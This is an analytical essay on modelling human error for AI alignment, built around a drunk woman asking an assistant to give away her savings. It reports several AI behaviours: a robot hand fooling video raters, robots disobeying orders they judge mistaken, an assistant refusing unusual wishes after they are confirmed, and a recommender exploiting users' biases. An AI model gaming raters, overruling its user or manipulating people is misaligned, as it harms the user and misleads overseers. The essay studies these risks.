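Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi, in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2022), found a way to measure a person's mistakes about what something is worth to her without knowing the correct value. They describe the same thing to her twice, once simply and once in a way that is hard to understand, and ask what she would pay for it each time. The right price for her is the same under both descriptions, so a gap between her two answers is a mistake.

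In an invented example, the woman says that she would pay 15 pounds today for a promise of 20.47 pounds in 72 days. She would then pay only 12 pounds for the proceeds of 10 pounds invested for 72 days at 1 per cent a day, compounded daily, although these also come to 20.47 pounds. Comparing the two prices doesn't require deciding how patient she ought to be. She undervalued the investment by a fifth, probably because she underestimated how fast compound interest grows.

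The method can also separate two effects of drink that are hard to distinguish in ordinary answers. Suppose that after several drinks she would pay 10 pounds for the simple promise and 8 for the investment. She still undervalues the investment by a fifth, so drink has not worsened her understanding of it, but she now cares less about money that arrives in ten weeks. If she would instead pay 10 and 5, she undervalues the investment by half, so drink has affected her understanding too. To test carry-over, a researcher could ask her, both sober and after drinking, how much 10 pounds will grow to. Her answer can be checked, and if errors carry over, her mistake about growth should account for the gap between her prices.

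Ambuehl and colleagues used their measure to compare two courses in financial education. The courses looked equally good when judged by financial literacy test scores or by the direction in which people's choices moved, but only one reduced the average size of people's mistakes. This is evidence against a simple form of carry-over, because better answers to checkable questions about interest did not guarantee better investment decisions, even though those decisions depended on interest. A possible reason is that a lesson on how fast money grows can persuade everyone to pay more, including people who were already paying enough.

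The method detects only misunderstandings of what is on offer. A person who misjudges how much she will enjoy being rich, or has false beliefs about what money is for, will misprice both descriptions equally. The method also needs two equivalent descriptions, which are easy to write for payments but difficult for moral questions. "Letting five people die" and "refusing to kill one person to save five" may describe the same event, but some people will reasonably think the difference between the descriptions matters.

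### Where carry-over should fail

In three kinds of case, there is reason to expect errors on value questions that ordinary checkable questions would not predict.

Self-interest is the easiest of these to study. A landlord asked whether rent controls are fair has money at stake, whereas someone checking an invented bill gains nothing from a particular total. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants played either the injured person or the defendant in a lawsuit and read the same case materials. They guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for guessing well, and said what settlement would be fair. Those playing the injured person guessed about $14,500 higher than those playing the defendant, and the settlement they considered fair was about $17,700 higher.

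So self-interest distorted a checkable answer almost as much as a value answer, even with a reward for accuracy. Errors fail to carry over here mainly when the researcher chooses checkable questions in which nobody has a stake. To model the landlord's answer, a researcher should give people a reason to hope for one answer to a checkable question and measure how far their answers shift. This is harder when people's interests are large or lifelong, because no experiment can offer a stake comparable to owning ten flats.

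People may form a value only while they answer a question about it, whereas the total of the bill was fixed before anyone asked. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that many of the participants in Bern may never have thought about how much power employers' associations should have. Some may have formed a view only as they listened to the group, and would have had no earlier answer for the pressure to distort. If asked again a month later, they might give the same view, and the repetition formula would then count it as reliable. An error model can treat such a view as one of several that the person could reasonably have reached, but the model's reliability figure then no longer measures how likely she is to be right.

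The most serious failures are errors that calm, sober people share. *Moral Development*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that societies that once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both. A slaveholder in 1780 could add up his accounts correctly and still approve of slavery when rested, unhurried and alone. Researchers who tested him under every condition in an error model would have found few impairments and consistent answers, and would have rated his approval as highly reliable. Comparing him with his neighbours would have raised the rating further.

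Factual beliefs can be wrong in the same way. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the substance nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, a mistake that tiredness would not explain, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

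A modeller could use such cases to estimate how often a whole community is confidently wrong. Suppose that one in ten of the factual claims experts agreed on a century ago turned out to be false (an invented figure), and that moral claims are wrong no more often. If each person were independently right nine times in ten, agreement among three people would give a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. If instead everyone is wrong together one time in ten, the ratio is only 9, however many people agree. This limit would stop an AI from treating a moral consensus as certain, but the AI still wouldn't know which part of the consensus is mistaken.

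The assumption that people do no worse on moral claims than on factual ones is also doubtful. Physicists could test the aether by experiment and had little to gain from believing in it, whereas slaveholders profited from slavery and could ignore the people best placed to object. Part of the defence of slavery rested on false factual claims about the enslaved people, which anyone willing to look could have checked. That part fits the model, but a slaveholder could have given up all those claims and still not have cared what happened to the people he owned.

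### What would make a considered answer wrong

Whether a calm, well-informed slaveholder was in error, and in what sense, depends on what moral claims are about. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) sets out several relevant views.

According to one form of moral realism, basic moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, slavery was wrong even if everyone alive would have approved of it under the best conditions. A considered answer is then only evidence of the truth, so an error model needs another error rate for how often considered answers are wrong. Nobody can measure that rate by comparing answers given under different conditions.

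Constructivists hold that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce when applied to people's actual moral views. The procedure might be to learn all the relevant facts and reflect until one's views fit together. On this view, a considered answer can be mistaken only if the good conditions differ from the right procedure, for example if the slaveholder had learned about prices and laws but not what slavery was like for the enslaved.

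Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes. Error theorists, for example, think all moral claims are false, so there is no true answer to compare a moral judgement with. The model could still predict what people would say after reflection, without implying that they would be right. Quasi-realists say that moral claims express attitudes, but that a moral view can still sensibly be called mistaken. Someone who says "I may be wrong about this" could mean that she might give up the view if she knew more or were more impartial. On this reading, her answer after reflection is a reasonable standard, though she can always ask whether an even better-informed person would reject it.

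These disagreements hardly affect the question about the woman's savings, because even a realist can accept that whether she wants to keep the money depends on her. The disagreements do matter when an AI asks people what is right and intends to act on the answer for everyone.

Dale and Saad examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which, if sound, would make the realist's extra error rate very high. These arguments claim that natural selection shaped our values and that it does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If evolution acted on our values as the pill acted on this belief, we have no good reason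 to hold them either.

An evolutionary argument directly challenges the carry-over assumption. An ancestor who couldn't tell two predators from three was less likely to have descendants, so evolution gave people some ability to get simple facts right. Dale and Saad report the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. If she is right, we can't infer anything about a sober person's accuracy on moral truths of the realist kind from her 90 per cent accuracy on bills. Experiments comparing sober and drunk people could not reveal the difference, because both groups have the same ancestors.

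Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some critics object that they would discredit too many of our other beliefs. Others use the arguments only against particular values, such as our taste for retribution or our preference for our own species, and rely on the rest to correct those.

Constructivism does not completely avoid the difficulty. In Dale and Saad's example, a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, but she would drop the belief if she reflected with full information, because of certain facts about evolution. Evidence for those facts is evidence that she is mistaken by her own standards. Realists and constructivists could both learn from an experiment in which researchers ask people about retribution, explain how the desire for it may have evolved, and ask again some weeks later. If people abandon a belief when they learn where it came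 from, it was probably not their considered answer, though a belief that survives is not necessarily true.

### Assuming a limit on errors

An AI developer might try to avoid measuring people's errors in each condition by assuming only that there are not too many. In the 2025 post on human error mentioned earlier, Irving assumes that people wrongly answer at most a small fraction ε (such as 0.01) of the questions in some collection, without assuming anything about which ones.

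He applies it to debate, a method of supervising AI systems in which one system, Alice, argues that a claim is true and another, Bob, tries to refute her. The debate breaks the claim into smaller questions, and people answer some of them. Irving suggests letting Bob overwrite any of the human answers, up to a fraction ε of the collection. If both systems are as capable as possible, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. A single human mistake in a crucial place would then not be enough to establish a false claim.

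The protection depends on which questions are asked. Suppose people are wrong about 1 per cent of the questions they normally face. Two AI systems that have learned to debate well may ask very different questions, and if half of these come from that 1 per cent, people will be wrong on about half of them. The dishonest waiter who charged for service twice exploited the same difference. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask but may not know which questions people normally face. The limit on errors is an assumption for either set of questions.

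A comment on the post shows that a limit on the total may achieve little. In a debate about one computer program, there might be an oracle that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop running. The questions that bear on the program under debate are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overwrite the answers to every one of them and stay within his limit. Questions about one woman's savings are likewise a tiny fraction of the questions that people answer, so people could be right 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong about everything that matters to her decision.

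Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, objected that nobody can verify ε for many of the questions we would want people to answer, because there are no true answers to compare theirs with. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a larger team with more expertise and more time. If they also know which questions will come up, they can compare people's quick answers with the more accurate ones and learn something about ε. For example, if the team disagreed with none of 300 randomly chosen quick answers, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that it would disagree with fewer than about 1 per cent of all the quick answers.

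This comparison measures how far quick answers differ from careful ones, which is also what an error model tries to predict for value questions. It misses errors that the careful team shares. A team of thoughtful slaveholders would have agreed with the quick judgments of other slaveholders and concluded that ε was small.

Irving also said that developers could set ε based on what keeps the system useful instead of what is safe. They would raise it until the system could no longer make progress on its task, then lower it a little. He conceded that this is not ideal. People may make more errors than a limit chosen this way allows for.

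Researchers could also estimate ε by measuring how often people are wrong about checkable facts and assuming that they are wrong about values no more often. This still relies on the carry-over assumption, but applies it to the overall error rate instead of to each condition separately. The overall rate is easier to estimate correctly because overestimates in one condition can offset underestimates in another, but it doesn't show in which conditions an answer deserves less trust.

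### Careful answers and confident mistakes

Irving's reply assumes that extra effort improves answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether two simple procedures helped people judge an AI system's answers more accurately. Neither gave an overall advantage. In their main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong.

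Recchia and colleagues could detect the problem because their questions had correct answers. If the woman asks an AI whether to give her savings away, reads about charities for an hour and comes back convinced that its advice was right, her friend can't tell whether she learned something or only looked for support for it. An error model that treats research as a good condition would raise its estimate of her reliability either way. The modeller could reduce this risk by having people answer before they hear the AI's view, and by measuring, on checkable questions, how much research helps people who have already heard a wrong answer.

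Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show a simple procedure helped. They think its participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the AI when they didn't. That strategy raises accuracy as long as the AI is usually right, but it doesn't check the AI's answers where people most need them checked. They caution that their own negative results cover only simple procedures in the settings they tested.

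Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if there are no clear criteria for success. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, yet people do it well. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people also get systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI. Value questions probably include both kinds. Few people get "Does this hurt?" wrong, even though it has no answer key. But nearly everyone may be wrong about "Would I be happier if I gave all my money away?"

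Their main concern is AI systems that do research on AI safety, but the reasoning applies to any system that learns from human judgements. Training rewards whatever people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people don't notice. One remedy is to train a system on tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally well on the others. Developers then have to predict whether the skill will transfer, because they can't test it on the tasks they care about. Assuming that people's errors carry over from facts to values means making the same kind of prediction about people.

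Some questions fall between checkable questions and questions about values, and these would allow a better test. A person deciding whether to move abroad can predict how satisfied she will be in a year, and a researcher can ask her a year later. Her later report is more independent of her prediction than a second opinion on the same day would be, though it is still imperfect, since she may have changed or may not want to admit a mistake. If drink, haste or a leading question worsened such predictions about as much as it worsened arithmetic, that would support carry-over in a case much closer to the decisions that matter.

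Bowkis and colleagues also warn against adding up pieces of evidence that share an assumption, because they all fail if the assumption is false. This objection applies to the tests of carry-over, each of which treats one answer as the standard. The conformity experiments use the answer a person gives without the group, the experiments on drink use the sober answer, and Irving's comparison uses the careful team's answer. Ten such tests that all favoured carry-over would therefore add very little to the case that the answers used as standards are right.

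## Deciding how much weight an answer gets

Suppose the woman in the restaurant has an AI assistant that can move money out of her account. After several drinks she tells it to give her savings to a charity, which would not have to return them. An assistant with an error model can use it in four ways. It can work out what she would have said without the mistake and act on that. It can give her answer less weight and combine it with other evidence about what she wants. It can ignore her answer. Or it can ask her again when she is sober.

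Correcting her answer requires the most knowledge, because the assistant has to know which way she went wrong and by how much. Asking her again only requires knowing that tomorrow's answer will probably be better than tonight's.

### An irreversible gift

The best choice depends on the stakes as well as on her accuracy. In this invented example, making the gift is worth 10 if her considered answer is to give the money away and −30 if it is to keep it. The assistant was undecided before she spoke, so her drunken request leaves it 60 per cent confident that she wants the gift. The expected value of making it at once is

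0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6

Refusing is worth 0. Waiting until morning costs 1 for the delay, and brings a sober answer that is right 90 per cent of the time. There is a 54 per cent chance that she wants to give the money away and says so, and a 4 per cent chance that she wants to keep it but says "give" by mistake. Otherwise she says "keep", and the assistant does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

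0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 − 1 = 3.2

and the assistant should ask again in the morning. If she had been sober when she made the request, the assistant would have been 90 per cent confident, and making the gift at once would have been worth 6.

| Request | Give at once | Ask again, then decide | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk | −6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Sober, and she thinks afresh the second time | 6 | 6.8 | 0 |
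| Sober, and half the time she repeats her first answer from memory | 6 | 5.9 | 0 |

It can also be worth asking a sober person twice, because a mistaken gift costs so much. But if she often repeats her first answer from memory, the second adds too little information to justify the delay.

With these stakes, the assistant should prefer giving at once over refusing only if it is more than 75 per cent confident. If the charity would return the money on request, the loss from a mistake might be 2 instead of 30. Giving at once based on what she said while drunk would then be worth 5.2, and waiting would be worth only 4.3.

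Nobody knows how well errors carry over from facts to values, but the uncertainty doesn't change the decision here. If the value-specific difference halves the odds that she means what she says when drunk, the assistant's confidence falls to 43 per cent and waiting is worth 1.1. If it doubles the odds, confidence rises to 75 per cent and waiting is worth 5. Waiting remains the best option in both cases.

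### Correcting an answer

Correction works best when a mistake comes from a false belief that someone else can identify. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study people who rate an AI's behaviour without fully understanding what it did. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for one holding it, and gave it a good rating. A system that learns directly from these ratings learns to put its hand in front of the ball, whereas one that has a model of what the raters believed can treat the ratings as approval of grasping.

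In the mathematical version, a rater cares about certain features of what the AI does, and each feature has a fixed value to her. Her rating and the true worth of the behaviour use the same values but different facts:

rating = sum of (how far she believes each feature is present × its value to her)

true worth = sum of (how far each feature is actually present × its value to her)

If the system knows what a rater believed, it can work out her values from her ratings and then apply them to the facts. Lang and Forré illustrate this with computer code. Suppose she gives 4 points to a program she thinks has no flaws, and −6 to a similar program in which she notices a security hole (these scores are invented). A hole is therefore worth −10 to her. If the first program also had a hole that she missed, its corrected score is −6.

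The correction is possible only because she noticed a security hole once. If she had missed every hole, her ratings would fit any value for security holes, including a positive one. In general, the features she believes she has seen must be varied enough to reconstruct the features of everything the AI could do. She can make many mistakes as long as she sometimes notices each kind of flaw.

These results are theoretical and assume that someone already knows the rater's beliefs, or at least has a model flexible enough to represent them. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large language model, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this part of their proposal speculative, because a model that imitates what people say may still internally represent things those people would miss.

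The same method could correct the woman's request if she believed her savings would last four years when they would last only four months. It would not help if drink had only made her care less about next year. Even where correction is possible, the assistant can usually do better by telling her how long the money would last and asking again. Correction is more useful for thousands of old ratings from people nobody can ask again.

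Raters can also be wrong about what an AI will be able to do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training from human feedback, describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. Suppose a safe action scores 0, and a risky one leads to a further choice that scores 10 if the AI chooses well and −10 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks the AI will choose well 80 per cent of the time values the risky action at 6 and recommends it. If the AI chooses well only 30 per cent of the time, following her advice scores −4 on average, so her advice is bad even if her values are exactly right.

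Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best-performing AI after training. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a rater's estimate of an action's worth is δ away from the ideal, the trained AI loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can lead to a loss of up to 10. They also trained simulated agents that sometimes moved at random on a grid with cliffs, and varied how much randomness the simulated rater expected. The agents did best when the rater expected the right amount at three of the four levels tested. At the other level, where agents moved at random a tenth of the time, they did better when the rater expected flawless movement (3.1 against 1.5).

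They then tested whether real people's ratings depend on such beliefs. Before choosing between pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and some saw no introductory video. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no introductory video. The analysis also used only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers in which they reported extreme confidence. Still, it suggests that a preference for cautious driving can reflect doubts about the driver's ability as well as a concern for safety. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the AI's limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Both remedies improve the conditions in which people answer,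 so their answers need less correction afterwards.

### Lowering the weight

If an error model gives only the accuracy of the woman's answers, the assistant can't say what she would have answered, but it can still weigh her answers against each other. For independent answers to a yes/no question, the right weight for each is the log-odds that it is correct, about 2.2 for her sober answers and 0.4 for her drunken ones. Six independent drunken requests to give the money away would therefore slightly outweigh one sober request to keep it, but five would not. If drink misleads her in the same way every time, the later requests add almost nothing to the first, so the assistant should not count them separately.

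In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open question whether training works better if developers weight people's judgements by the confidence they express. Developers could do this within a rater, by giving less weight to the choices they are less sure of, or between raters, by giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Weighting within a rater is closer to what an error model does, and it avoids giving one person's values more influence than another's. But stated confidence is a risky substitute for measured accuracy, because people can be very sure of wrong answers to questions that mislead nearly everyone.

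AISI also asks whether it helps to give people more time for each judgement if that means collecting fewer judgements. Suppose quick answers are right 70 per cent of the time and slow ones 80 per cent, and one slow answer takes as long as five quick ones. A majority of five independent quick answers is right about 84 per cent of the time, so the quick answers are better, though they may not be if a leading question pushes all five people the same way.

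The institute assumes that somebody could in theory know how good an AI's outputs are, even if it isn't obvious at the time. Researchers can then compare weighting schemes by checking which one picks out the better outputs. For the woman's savings, they could only check which scheme best predicts what she says when sober.

On checkable questions, the evidence for weighting by confidence is mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used an AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's, and the combination checked facts more accurately than either did alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the items, so even perfect weights could have added at most 8.9 points. An AI would still need the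 woman's answer about what she wants, because most of its evidence on that question comes from her.

Jain and colleagues also found that people trusted an AI assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. If the same is true of value questions, an assistant that asks the woman again in the morning should show her the balance of her account and the cost of her rent, but not its opinion of the gift.

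### Setting an answer aside

Economists have a way to exclude doubtful choices without estimating an error rate. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) begins with all of a person's choices in every condition. Roughly, it ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the woman keeps her savings when sober and gives them away when drunk, neither option ranks above the other. The ranking therefore never contradicts a choice, but it doesn't order options when her choices between them conflict.

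An analyst can rank more options by excluding suspect choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that the person misunderstood her options, for example because her attention or memory failed. If the analyst excludes the woman's drunken choice on these grounds, the woman keeps her savings in every remaining choice, so keeping them ranks above giving them away. Excluding choices can only remove conflicts, so the ranking becomes more complete.

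Checkable questions can supply this evidence. If several drinks make people misjudge how long a sum of money will last, an analyst has reason to think the woman misunderstood the gift, but only if she had drunk enough to have this effect.

Bernheim explains that the framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without reference to well-being or to objectives behind the choices. An error model treats each answer as evidence of a considered answer that nobody observes, so it can use a drunken answer that the economists' rule would discard. If the woman says "keep" after four drinks while her companions urge her to give, her refusal may be quite good evidence. But when the error rate is so uncertain that a drunken "give" could be weak evidence for either conclusion, ignoring it loses little and makes the rule easier for her to understand.

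In the gift example, if the assistant sets the drunken request aside, its confidence returns to 50 per cent. Waiting is then worth 2, so the assistant should still ask her in the morning. It must at least remember that she raised the subject, or it would have no reason to ask.

### When the AI thinks a person is mistaken

One objection is that an AI with an error model can overrule people whenever it thinks they are mistaken. This is especially worrying if the AI corrects their answers. If the model estimates a drunk person's accuracy at below 50 per cent, her "no" becomes evidence for "yes", and an assistant that corrected her instructions could transfer the money because she had told it not to.

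Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that there can be good reason to overrule people. In their model, a person who knows what she wants gives a robot a series of orders, some of which may be mistaken. The robot infers her wishes from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. The best robot always obeys if she never makes mistakes, but otherwise it sometimes disobeys, and on average achieves more of what she wants than a robot that follows every order. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

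These results assume that the robot has the right model of her. In simulations, when Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, suppose the woman wants to give her money to a charity because it once helped her sister. If the assistant's model has no place for gratitude, her request will look like a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many possible reasons rather than too few.

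Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. One standard method of inference chooses the wishes that make the person's orders most probable. A robot using this method will obey a first order if any wish it can represent would make that order the best one. In their test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it would often have refused, the person probably cares about something outside its model, and the robot goes on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

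The law has long dealt with people who seem to be making a mistake. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions, and nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Anyone who claims that she lacks capacity must show, on the balance of probabilities, that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain prevents her from making this decision at this time. This means she is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The impairment can be temporary, so severe drunkenness may qualify. Others must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, and before deciding for her they must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and when. If she is drunk and the decision can safely wait until morning, that is a strong reason to wait.

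The Act lets a capable person decide even if she is probably wrong, whereas an error model provides no natural point at which to stop overruling her. Suppose she is sober and says yes to a leading question about the gift, which leaves the assistant 61 per cent confident that she means it. On expected value alone, the assistant should not make the gift, yet she clearly has the capacity to decide. The assistant could combine the two approaches by using the error model to decide when to ask again, and treating her next answer as final if she has capacity.

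### Discounting the condition and not the content

A designer could adopt a rule like the Act's and let the assistant discount an answer because of the conditions in which the woman gave it, but never because of its content. If she is sober and rested and the question is neutral, "give" counts for as much as "keep". The assistant also may not infer that she is confused from her wish to give her money away.

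Bayes' rule makes this difficult, because the prior odds depend on the content of the answer. Suppose only 5 per cent of people want to give their savings away. An assistant that starts from this figure will be 42 per cent confident that a user wants to, even after the user asks while drunk and confirms it sober the next morning. It needs 75 per cent confidence to act, so it will refuse. An AI that reasons this way is most likely to refuse people with unusual wishes, including those who have thought carefully about them.

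Ignoring how rare a wish is also does harm. If an assistant puts a neutral question to 1,000 sober people and 50 of them want to give, then at 90 per cent accuracy 45 of these will say so, along with 95 people who don't want to give. If it makes all 140 gifts, two-thirds will be mistakes. If it asks everyone who said "give" to confirm on another day, and their errors are independent, about 50 will confirm, and 81 per cent of them will mean it. At the stakes above, and counting the harm from delays, this policy does about as much good as harm, which is far better than making all 140 gifts. It also treats everyone who wants to make such a gift alike, without judging whose reasons are good. The policy should do better for people who raise the subject themselves, because they are probably mistaken less often than people answering a question.

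This remedy treats "give" and "keep" differently, since nobody has to confirm a decision to keep her savings, which she can reverse tomorrow. Leading questions require a similar exception. After a question that pushes towards yes, the assistant should trust "no" more than "yes", which looks like discounting an answer for its content. A designer can test whether the discount is fair by reversing the question. If the assistant would discount "keep" just as heavily after an equally strong push towards keeping, it is responding to the push. If it only ever discounts "give", its own view of the gift has probably influenced the model.

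The designer can also limit what the assistant may do when it discounts her answer. It could be allowed to delay an irreversible action and ask again, but not to do the opposite of what she says. Once she confirms the request when sober, it would have to carry it out. Correction would then apply only to past ratings used in training, where a mistake affects one piece of evidence among many. The woman could also set some of the rules in advance, such as telling the assistant not to move more than 500 pounds after she has been drinking. That gives her a say in how it treats her later, though it still favours her sober self.

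### Using the model against people

Knowledge of human error can also be used to cause errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system that knows only people's irrationalities can exploit them without offering anything in return, while a system that knows only people's values has to offer them something they want in exchange for serving its goals. They therefore think an AI should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases and then deducing their values from behaviour. This is an objection to the whole plan of fitting an error model first.

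They illustrate it with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos a day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on her irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. The probability that she finishes a video is

e^(−A² − B²)

where A is the distance between the video and her preferences, and B is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Only A affects how much she benefits. Her benefit is 10 − 100A², measured against whatever else she could have been doing.

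A system with information about both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points a day worse off. A system that always chose the video closest to users' preferences got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them about 3 points better off. Among the systems that pursued views, the one that started with information about preferences only did the least harm, though it became more harmful as it learned users' weaknesses. The one that started with information about weaknesses only was the worst at first and improved as it learned what users liked.

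*AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) applies the conclusion to AIs at every level of power and alignment, but the simulation supports a narrower claim. All the harmful systems were trying to maximise views, and the harm came from combining that goal with what they knew. They learned from what users watched, so the system that began with no knowledge gradually approached the one that knew everything. Withholding an error model from such a system would delay the harm without preventing it. The delay could still matter if developers are correcting the system's goals, which is one of the situations that concern Gorman and Armstrong.

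Learning values directly also requires modelling mistakes, because whoever labels statements as people's real preferences has to judge when people misstate them. But a designer can limit what the AI knows. A table of average error rates for drunk, tired and hurried people would give a manipulator little that a salesman doesn't already know. A record of which phrasings sway a particular woman would be much more dangerous, though it would also make the model more accurate about her. The designer could keep such a record in a separate program that receives an answer and the conditions under which it was given, and returns only a weight. The assistant that chooses when and how to question her would never see the record. It could still learn some of its contents by trying many phrasings and comparing the weights, unless the designer also limits how often it can ask for one.
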